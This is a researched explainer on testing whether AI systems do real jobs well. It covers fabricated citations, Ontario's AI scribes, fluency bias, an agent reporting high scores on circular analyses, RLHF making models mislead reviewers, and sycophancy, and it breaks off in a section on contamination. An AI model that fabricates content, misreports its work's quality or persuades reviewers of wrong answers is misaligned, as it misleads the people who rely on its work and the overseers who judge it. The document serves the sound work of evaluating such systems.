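# Testing whether an AI system does a job well, without being misled by fluent output

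## What it means to measure whether a model does a job well

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next, one short piece at a time. Developers train these models further to follow instructions, and companies and governments now use them to draft reports, summarise documents and take notes. To measure whether a model does such a job well, an evaluator gives it cases for which somebody can establish what a good result is, then records how often and how badly it falls short. This is difficult because output can be fluent, meaning smooth, confident and well presented, without being correct. For example, a model can cite an article that does not exist, with plausible authors, a plausible title and a real-sounding journal. People in the field call such fabrications hallucinations.

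South Africa's government ran into this problem in 2026 with its draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy. Cabinet approved the draft for public comment in March, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published it on 10 April. It had 86 pages and 67 references. About two weeks later, the news outlet News24 reported that an AI tool had almost certainly invented at least six of the references. Some of the journals did not exist, and others had never published the cited articles, according to McLeod (2026), in *Withdraw AI policy, Malatsi told as fake citations row grows*. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The draft was formally withdrawn in June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially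 retracted*, 2026).

People had read the draft before it came out. According to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Malatsi said in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first version on. The minister's own explanation, which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline, was *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Vigorous comments on the text did not make up for the failure to check its references.

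Consulting firms have supplied similar cases. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Deloitte cited several fake studies, with real researchers' names attached, in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. Reports of hallucinations in publications by KPMG (Moon, 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*) and PwC (The Irish Times, 2026, *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations*) followed in 2026. In November, Accenture was accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*). These cases don't show how common such errors are. They probably also give a skewed picture of which kinds occur, because anyone with a library catalogue can expose an invented article, but a catalogue search won't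 reveal a wrong figure or a missing clause.

### Three questions about one piece of work

Readers of a finished document tend to treat three questions as one: whether it reads well, whether it is correct, and whether it is good enough for the decision that rests on it. The South African draft read well enough for Cabinet to approve it, but it was not fully correct, because at least six references pointed to sources that do not exist. Judging the policy's proposals would require a separate examination. The draft was a national policy put out for public comment, and commenters need to be able to look up the evidence. Malatsi judged that the failure had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility". In a private note of first ideas, the same six references would have wasted only an hour of somebody's time.

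A dispute in New Zealand shows that a report can contain errors and still be good enough for some decisions. Deloitte charged Wellington's city council $435,000 for a report that found 330 surplus staff. Council papers later identified errors in it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026). Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary regardless of hours worked, treated roles with "project" in the title as duplicates, and overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million. A more accurate surplus, according to the papers, was 284, before any correction for other doubtful assumptions. The mayor gave no details to support his claim that AI wrote large parts of the report, nobody has shown that AI caused the errors, and Deloitte stands by its conclusions. Either figure would give a councillor the same answer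 about whether the council has too many staff, but the difference of 46 jobs matters to a manager deciding how many posts to cut.

A material error is one that would change what the user of the work does. A critical error is one so serious that a single instance may rule out using the system. Deciding whether a mistake is material or critical requires knowing who will use the work and for what.

A hypothetical company handles 4,000 supplier contracts a year. A language model writes a memo on the company's obligations and deadlines under each contract. The managers who act on the memos are not lawyers.

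### The parts of an assessment

Ontario's purchase of AI scribes provides a real assessment to compare with the invented one. An AI scribe is software that listens to a conversation between a patient and a health professional and writes the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested competing products and approved 20 vendors that health-care providers could buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

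Every vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its system produced. A benchmark is a set of tasks like this, given to every system and scored by a fixed method. Supply Ontario's benchmark had only two tasks, while published benchmarks often contain hundreds or thousands.

To score the output, an evaluator then needs a reference answer, which is an answer established independently of the model. The scribes' notes could be checked against the recordings. If the doctor on the recording prescribed one drug and the note named another, the note was wrong, however professional it looked. For the contract memos, someone competent would have to read the contract and list its obligations before seeing the memo.

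A reviewer is a person who judges outputs in an assessment. Ontario's reviewers were medical professionals from the health organisations OntarioMD and Ontario Health. Their work was part of a 530-point scoring scheme that covered everything from the accuracy of the notes to the vendor's presence in the province. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each scored separately. It is meant to keep reviewers from relying on a general impression instead of judging each point, though the choice of criteria and their weights can defeat that purpose.

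The remaining part is the human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The Auditor General's account of the procurement doesn't mention one. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. That looks alarming, but without doctors' notes from the same recordings, nobody can say how much worse it is than ordinary practice. A baseline does not excuse an error, but it lets a buyer see how many errors the current arrangement already produces.

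### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A written exam on traffic rules is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules but a poor test of whether they can park. Similarly, a model's high marks on a law exam are weak evidence that it will find a cancellation deadline in the annex of a supplier contract.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. If a kitchen scale shows 480 grams for a bag of flour and 530 grams a minute later, the cook has no reason to believe either figure. Reliability does not guarantee validity. A scale that always reads 50 grams too high gives the same wrong weight every time.

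Reliability is harder to establish for language models than for most software, because the same model given the same document can write a different text on each run. Supply Ontario's procedure did not measure this variation. Vendors produced their notes offline, with no live demonstration, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General pointed out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times. There is no evidence that any did, but the effect would have been large. Suppose a system names the right drug on half its runs, and each run is independent. A vendor who ran it three times and submitted the best note would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of submitting one with the right drug. Evaluators would conclude that the system is usually right, although a doctor using it would get the right drug in only half of the notes.

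A result can also change with the choice of cases. Seventeen of the 20 approved systems missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, but only six did so in both. If the evaluators had used only one of the recordings, as many as 14 systems might have appeared free of this fault, although only three avoided it in both. Results can vary further because two reviewers may score the same note differently.

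### Why an average score does not settle whether to trust a system

All 20 approved systems made at least one kind of error in the test, and Supply Ontario's evaluators had noted the errors before the systems were approved. Nine systems fabricated content. Some notes contained therapy referrals or blood test orders that nobody on the recording had mentioned, and the statement "no masses found" appeared where nobody had discussed masses. These systems passed because of how the test was scored. The table groups the points and averages the Auditor General published.

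| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of contract terms | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

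The approved vendors averaged 91% of the available points for clinical format, which included note templates and the handling of several speakers, and 60% for accuracy. A points total works as a weighted average, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Approval required 371 points overall, with no minimum on any single criterion at this stage. A vendor with zero for accuracy and average marks on everything else would have passed with 393 points.

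The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy and security more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but rejected the change in weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave these matters appropriate weight. The minimum scores are more important, because with a minimum score for accuracy, a zero on accuracy guarantees failure whatever its weight. Without one, since the pass mark was 70% of the total, accuracy would have had to carry more than 30% of the points to have the same effect.

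Even a score for accuracy alone counts errors equally when they differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose two models each produce a correct memo for 95% of the invented company's contracts, which leaves 200 wrong memos a year. One model's errors are all in the name of the supplier's contact person. The other model's errors all give cancellation deadlines a month too late, so managers miss the real deadlines and the company pays for another year of services it does not want. The company could accept only the first model, although both have the same score.

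The other weakness of an average is that it depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a system is right on 98% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones. It scores 95.2% on a test where nine in ten cases are routine, but 86.8% in daily work if only six in ten are. The tests of another system in the Auditor General's report, which verifies people's identity from their faces, show how such a mismatch between test and use can arise. In its 2022 report, the vendor called its test group of 214 people "too small". A later test of the component that detects fake faces included people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, but no one in between.

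A test before purchase is meant to predict how a system will perform in use, so dismissing errors because they occurred in testing defeats the test's purpose. Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, defended the government by saying that the scribes' errors had occurred during testing and not in appointments with patients, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He was right that the audit does not document harm to patients. The tests also predate April 2025, when the purchasing arrangement took effect, and current systems may do better.

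A better defence is that a doctor can correct the note before it affects the patient. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review what the scribe writes, although the software did not require them to confirm that they had. A doctor who took part in the conversation has a fair chance of noticing the wrong drug. The managers in the contract example are less able to notice errors, because they have not read the contract and could not easily interpret it if they did. They may therefore need a much lower error rate than the doctor does.

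## Why errors in fluent work go unnoticed

A manager who cannot check a memo against the contract will still form an opinion of it. When people judge statements they cannot verify, one influence is how easily they take the words in, which psychologists call processing fluency. This is part of the reader's experience, while "fluency" has so far referred to a quality of the text. But smooth, well-presented prose is usually easy to take in, so findings about one are relevant to the other.

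### Ease of reading and judgments of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often than chance. The colour of the letters has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the ease of reading must have influenced the answers.

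*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of ease besides colour, including legible handwriting, readable fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent.

The colour effect is now in doubt. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When the researchers pooled their results with earlier published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. The 1999 result therefore doesn't show that a clean typeface gets a bad report approved. Studies of whole performances are closer to reading a consultant's report, and the most famous of them used a lecture.

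### The Dr. Fox lecture

In a 1973 study, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes the lecture as deliberate nonsense, full of contradictions and meaningless references to unrelated topics. The actor delivered it with humour and warmth and then took questions. In all three audiences, favourable answers to the questionnaire outnumbered unfavourable ones, and no listener detected the hoax. The magazine *Significance* describes an audience of psychiatrists and psychologists in which everyone agreed that Dr. Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said that his material was well organised.

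These results are less damning than they look, because an actor with good jokes does present his material in an interesting way, whatever the material is. The researchers also didn't compare the ratings with those for a sensible lecture delivered in the same style.

Ware and another colleague, Williams, later varied delivery and content separately. In one experiment, 207 students each watched one of six lectures and then took a 26-question test, according to the abstract reprinted by ncbi rofl in *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*. Students who watched the livelier lectures did better on the test, but the lively delivery also hid differences in content. Knight reports that in a follow-up, students who heard a flat delivery gave lower ratings to lectures with little content. When the delivery was expressive, students' ratings did not reflect how much the lecture covered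 or how much they had learned.

Researchers showed the 1973 video to several new groups of students for *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). The students again rated it well, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned anything. They had enjoyed it and recognized it as a show. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of a database of replications, therefore lists the result as mixed.

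A fluent performance is harder to judge when it has real content. In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues filmed an instructor explaining a scientific concept in two ways. In one video she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective, and thought they had learned more from her, but Times Higher Education's *Great lecture* reports that they had learned about the same amount. A model's faulty memo is more like these videos than like Dr. Fox's nonsense, because most of it is sensible and the reader has to notice that one clause is wrong or missing.

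### Why fluency is a weaker sign in models than in people

Trusting fluent work can be reasonable. People may do it because, in their experience, what is easy to take in has tended to be true. *Reversing the Truth Effect* presents three experiments on this idea. People normally rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, because repetition makes it easier to process. The effect reversed when participants were first trained on examples in which easy statements tended to be false. So people learn this habit and can unlearn it, at least in a laboratory.

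Their experience can mislead them, though. In the five experiments of *Truth feels easy*, with 712 participants, people found true statements easier to read than false ones, but only when they knew whether the statements were true. Part of the ease therefore came from what they already believed, and they might later take it as evidence that a statement is true.

Readers had a better reason to trust fluency when authors were human. It takes years of practice to write a smooth memo on the termination clauses of a supply contract, and most people who can do it have also learned what termination clauses do. Those who haven't tend to misuse the terms or become vague at the difficult points. People could fake the signs of competence, but doing so for the single Dr. Fox lecture took a specially written script and a gifted actor.

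A model can write smoothly about a contract it has misread. As Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues point out in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), training a model to predict the next piece of text rewards coherence and plausibility over accuracy, so its prose can sound as confident about a clause it invented as about one that is in the contract.

The reader then loses a useful clue about where to look for errors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 of the company's 4,000 memos are wrong. If people had written them, perhaps 90% of the correct memos would look polished but only 40% of the wrong ones. A lawyer who checked only the 500 rough-looking memos would find 120 of the 200 errors. If a model had written them, and 99% looked polished whether right or wrong, the lawyer would have 40 rough memos to check and would find two errors. Fluency may still help a buyer tell a very poor model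 from a good one, but it is little help in telling a good model's correct memos from its wrong ones.

### Twenty professionals and a circular prediction

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 employees of a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to complete a data-science task with an AI agent, a system that carries out work in several steps, such as writing and running code. The task came from a real hiring test that applicants had several days to complete without AI.

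The participants had to build a prototype to predict which employees would leave a company, using data on their meetings, emails and other working habits. The data did not show who had left, so it lacked what data scientists call the label, the thing to be predicted. The written instructions stated this. Participants had to construct a plausible substitute for the label and explain what a prediction based on it could and could not show.

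When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, its reasoning was circular. For example, it might label everyone who works long evenings and has few contacts with colleagues as "likely to leave", then train a program to predict that label from the same two facts. The program would rediscover the rule the agent had just made up, with an accuracy of around 90% or more, but nobody would have learned anything about who resigns. The agent still delivers a complete notebook, a document combining code, results and commentary, and reports an excellent score in the commentary. Most readers would take such a high score as a sign of success, though an experienced data scientist would be suspicious of it.

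Fifteen of the 20 participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of their notebooks contained the circular prediction, and none of the 11 participants who wrote them noticed. Ma and colleagues had classed participants as experts or novices by their self-reported data-science skills, and by that measure seven of the 11 were novices and four were experts. The only participants who recognised the circularity were two experts, both data scientists, whose notebooks were not among the 11.

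Expertise helped but did not guarantee understanding. On questions about what they had just built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had given all the work to several agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

A manager who judged the notebooks by how complete they looked would have favoured the participants who understood them less well. The seven participants with the best understanding had finished, on average, 30% of what the task required, while the other 11 whom the researchers could score had finished 76%. Two designers submitted notebooks with every required part but could not answer any questions about how the notebooks worked.

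Asking the AI to check its own work did not help the two participants who the paper says tried it. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks but missed the circularity. The model that the researchers used to help with grading sometimes missed it too, and the human graders had to correct its scores.

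The participants' confidence was not a good guide to the quality of their notebooks either. Before the session, they rated how far they trusted AI with data-science work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those who trusted it more were more confident afterwards that their output was good, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly). Trust had no significant correlation with how complete or valid the notebooks were. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but on this evidence a participant's confidence is a better guide to their attitude to AI than to the quality of their notebook.

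The same 20 people also reviewed a plan and a notebook for a different analysis, this time without AI. The analysis covered who in a company used an AI assistant and whether using it was associated with more meetings and email. The researchers had planted eight errors in the two documents to see which ones the participants would find.

| Planted error | How a reader could find it | Found in either document (of 20) | Found in the notebook (of 20) |
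|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users dropped from an analysis of who uses the tool | Reading the text | 14 | 5 |
| Only one measure of use, though others were available | Reading the text | 12 | 8 |
| Staff grouped by department but not by seniority | Reading the text | 12 | 9 |
| Unsuitable chart chosen for presenting the results | Reading the text | 8 | 4 |
| Arbitrary cut-off treated as a conclusion | Reading the text | 5 | 2 |
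| Chart scale that makes tiny differences look large | Checking against the figures | 3 | 3 |
| Code that does not do what the text claims | Checking against the code | 0 | 0 |
| Finding of almost no relationship, never stated in the write-up | Checking against the results | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the most striking error, which none of the 20 reviewers flagged. The analysis found correlations of about −0.005, which means practically no relationship, but the write-up explained only what a high or a negative correlation would have meant and never stated the actual finding.

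The totals somewhat exaggerate the contrast between reading and checking. The five errors that a reader could find in the text appeared in both documents, so reviewers had two chances to catch them, while the other three were only in the notebook. Some of the five, such as grouping staff by department, are also matters of judgment that a reviewer can easily comment on. In the notebook alone, an average of 5.6 people still found each error in the text, compared with an average of one for each error that required checking.

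People commented vigorously on the text of South Africa's draft AI policy, but nobody looked up the references. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, people judged models' answers in three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. The evaluators came to rely more on surface cues, and they confused criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency.

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating. Their sample was small and came from one company, and everyone did the same task with the same tool. Participants also had only half an hour, and might well have found the problem if they had had to defend their notebook to colleagues a week later. The study shows that people who work with data for a living can read, run and submit a meaningless result, but it cannot establish how often experts miss such errors.

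### Length and confident wording

Some features of a text affect readers' trust but have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The explanations that came with the answers had three levels of expressed certainty and three lengths.

Readers were least confident when the explanation contained "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording was assured. This held in all three versions of the experiment, across the models and types of question used. In each version, the data were more than a hundred times as probable if the wording affected readers' confidence as if it did not.

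Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Length is therefore a worse guide than expressed doubt, which is useful if the model tends to be wrong when it writes "I am not sure."

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises several experiments that fit this pattern. In one, by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. In another, people who saw one explanation at a time trusted explanations that misrepresented the model's reasoning as much as genuine ones. Showing users a confidence score brought their trust closer to the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because they still couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

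Kim and colleagues also found that sources and inconsistencies in the text reduced reliance on wrong answers. Sources presumably help only if someone opens them, since an invented reference looks much like a real one. Inconsistencies help because readers can see them on the page, so a writer who removes them without correcting the answer also removes a warning.

### Training on human approval

Readers' preferences also affect how models are trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to train a language model after it has learned to predict text. Developers collect people's judgments of a set of outputs, then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments, because asking people about every new output would cost too much. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

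Developers who use RLHF want correct and useful work, but the procedure rewards answers based on a prediction of human approval. If reviewers approve wrong answers that look right, a model can earn more reward by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate, even if nobody intends it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less accurate once it is a target.

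Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In a reading task, the model received a long passage, a question and two possible answers, then chose one answer and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers in both tasks judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct decisions.

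For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated judgments from a similar reading task, and the other imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose simple tests because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on them.

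| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the rate at which reviewers accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming, although the models had barely become more accurate. With the task-specific reward, reviewers were then wrong in 58.5% of their judgments, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

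The models' mistakes had become harder to notice. Before RLHF, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which readers easily noticed. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote but failed many in the full set.

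As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often.

The study is most open to challenge on the researchers' description of their setup as a standard form of RLHF. Three other researchers, who had planned to build on the study, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage in the reading task. It could therefore reward plausibility but not correctness. The code also cut off each passage early when training the language model. Using another model, the critics estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. With those passages, the language model could do little but guess and argue well. In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

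The critics reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or on details of the instructions, as well as on the missing text.

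The rerun covered only one of the three settings. The critics did not repeat the study with human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted fewer of the retrained model's wrong answers.

In their reply, the original researchers stood by their conclusion. They said they had left out the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document before rating an answer. They added that shortened texts are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may well have the same problem. They had not instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for doing so.

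The reply is partly right, since some raters are hurried. But a reviewer with three minutes and a passage can look something up, unlike a reward model with no passage. The measurements of the human reviewers also still stand. People with the source in front of them and a financial reason to be right accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that training had made persuasive. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models has much weaker support than the paper's title suggests. The increases of 24 and 18 points should not be applied to current products, which differ greatly from the small models in the experiment.

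The broader worry does not depend on this experiment, and even the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The best-documented result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when these are sycophantic, assertive or long. They also describe a model whose answers became longer and worse when it was trained on a reward learned from users' upvotes on question-and-answer websites.

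Ratings from ordinary users may be riskier to rely on than those from paid reviewers, who are at least told to look for mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed.

An evaluator who asks people whether a model's work seems good is therefore relying on much the same kind of judgment that developers may already have trained the model to do well on. If the managers in the contract example rated every memo highly, their ratings would be weak evidence that the deadlines were right. Statistical methods can remove some of the advantage that length and formatting give in such ratings, but somebody has to compare the memo with the contract to find a wrong deadline.

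## Turning a job into a test

Checking a memo against its contract shows whether that memo is right, but the company needs a planned test to find out how a model would do on a whole year's contracts. It has to do most of the planning before anyone sees an output, because people who have read a few polished memos and heard a score find it hard to set a standard that the score would fail. The company and the details of its test below are invented.

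### The decision

The company first writes down the decision that the test will inform and the result that would change it. The decision is whether managers may act on the memos without a lawyer reading the contract. If the model misses termination deadlines, a lawyer will keep reading every contract.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the same starting point and builds assessments around an organisation's own objectives. The risk adviser Larry Marks welcomed this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026), because organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. One sign of this problem is that two managers give different answers when asked which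 result would have stopped the project.

The same score can support one decision and not another. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The decision also determines which errors to count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives an example in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): a company that uses AI to screen job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about keeping out weak ones. For the contract memos, missing a real deadline does more harm than listing a false one, so the company counts the two separately.

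### Choosing the cases

The company's lawyers then list the kinds of contract the job involves. They sort last year's 4,000 contracts by type and length and randomly draw 5% of each group, which gives 200 cases.

| Type | Length | Contracts last year | Cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Up to 20 pages | 1,900 | 95 |
| Goods | Over 20 pages | 300 | 15 |
| Services | Up to 20 pages | 800 | 40 |
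| Services | Over 20 pages | 500 | 25 |
| Software | Up to 20 pages | 300 | 15 |
| Software | Over 20 pages | 200 | 10 |
| Total | | 4,000 | 200 |

Without the groups, a random draw could contain only three or four long software contracts. Even ten are too few to judge the model separately on that group. To do that, the company could draw 50 instead, but it would then have to give each of them less weight in the overall accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 60% of long software contracts and 98% of all others. Without the weighting, the enlarged test would show about 90% accuracy, when the figure for the whole year is about 96%.

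The lawyers also list awkward features that can occur in any group. In some contracts, a later amendment changes the termination date. In others, the date is in an annex, or the pages are poor scans. Some have no termination deadline, and a correct memo has to include that fact rather than a made-up deadline. If the random draw contains none of these, the company can add a few by hand, but it should report them separately, because hand-picked cases can't show how often errors occur.

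People are not good at guessing what a model will find difficult, which is a reason not to have an experienced lawyer pick 200 instructive contracts, even if that seems quicker. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that the difficulty the question writers had assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the models.

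Choosing test cases because they are easy to get causes a similar problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 12.3% took all their items from readily available sources, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. A company can discover a skewed selection early by comparing the mix of cases in the test with the mix in its archive. Otherwise it may find out only when the model does worse in its first month of use than it did in the test.

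### Reference answers and error classes

Two lawyers separately read each of the 200 contracts and list its obligations and deadlines before seeing any memo. They then compare lists and settle differences by rereading the contract. Where the wording allows two readings, the reference answer records both. If only one lawyer made the list, a mistake in it would count as the model's error, and nobody would notice unless someone rechecked the memos marked wrong.

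The lawyers also decide which mistakes are critical and which are material. Omitting a termination deadline from the memo, or giving a date that is too late, is critical. A wrong payment term, such as 60 days instead of 30, is material. A misspelled contact name is neither. A termination date that is a week too early is a borderline case. The lawyers class it as material because it leaves managers less time to think but does not stop the company from ending the contract.

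If reviewers decided how serious an error was only after finding it, they might be more lenient towards an otherwise excellent memo. They would then put the same mistake in different severity classes, or narrow the definition of "critical" after seeing the first results.

Nobody can foresee every kind of mistake, and the International Network accepts that evaluators may need to refine their scoring criteria after seeing early outputs. The company can refine its criteria using some of the 3,800 contracts outside the test.

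### Fixing the set-up

The score depends on the test setup as well as the model. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. In February 2026 it upgraded the software around the models, the computing environment and the limits on how much text the models could process. Scores improved significantly when it retested key models, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

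The company therefore writes down the exact model version, the provider, the instructions, the settings and the tools, and keeps them the same for all 200 memos. The provider matters because two companies can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one compresses it to save money. Without these records, nobody could tell whether a later change in the score came from the model, the provider or a reworded instruction.

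Rewording alone can be enough. The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, found that an agent can fail when someone phrases a request differently without changing its meaning. The company will want to find good instructions before the test, but it has to do so on other contracts. According to the International Network, tuning a system on the cases used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three separate sets:

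- two to five cases for first experiments
- about 70 to 80% of the cases for tuning
- the remaining 20 to 30% for the final test

These shares are a rule of thumb for evaluators with few cases. The company has thousands, so it can tune on 100 other contracts and keep all 200 for the test. If it tuned on those 200, the score would probably fall on new contracts.

A test has to allow the same number of attempts as the job. A manager will receive one memo per contract, so the first memo counts. Choosing the best of several would overstate the model's ability, as it could have done for Ontario's AI scribes. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, which is why the Princeton researchers ran each task five times. If the model always fails on amended contracts, the company can send those to a lawyer, but it can't do that if the model fails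 on different contracts each time.

An average hides this difference. In NIST's analysis, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. Compared with the argument puzzles, the models' results on the table puzzles were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but varied more from one question to the next.

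Tools and files can also reveal the answer. Epoch AI cuts off network access during its tests and deletes each software project's later history, because that history contains the human solution. The company's folders may hold something similar, such as an email in which last year's lawyer told a manager the termination date. New contracts won't come with such an email, so the company should remove it from the test.

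### The pass mark

The company decides that the model passes if none of the 200 memos contains a critical error and no more than ten contain a material one. At ten in 200, about 200 memos a year would contain a material error. The company accepts this because a wrong payment term is usually noticed when the invoice arrives and is easy to correct. It allows no critical errors because missing a termination deadline means paying for another year. A test without critical errors would not prove that the model never misses a deadline, though it would be stronger evidence with more cases.

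In preregistration, researchers agree on their methods and objectives before collecting data. The International Network considers this best practice and recommends that evaluators also approve a draft of the results report before they start working with the model. The draft can have blanks for the numbers and include a sentence on what happens if the model fails.

Suppose the company had set no pass mark, and the test found one memo with a missed deadline and 14 others with material errors. Someone would point out that 92.5% of the memos were sound, and someone else that the missed deadline was in an unusual contract. Both statements would be true, and the model would probably be approved. It is a warning sign when people give reasons for tolerating an error only after they find it, or when the pass mark is just below the score.

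If the model fails, the company can improve the instructions and test again, but it needs new cases. Otherwise it will be tuning the instructions to the same 200 cases it uses to test them.

### Private cases and contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or their answers. The model can then score well by remembering them. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of progress in AI programming. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, announced in February 2026 that it would no longer report scores on it.

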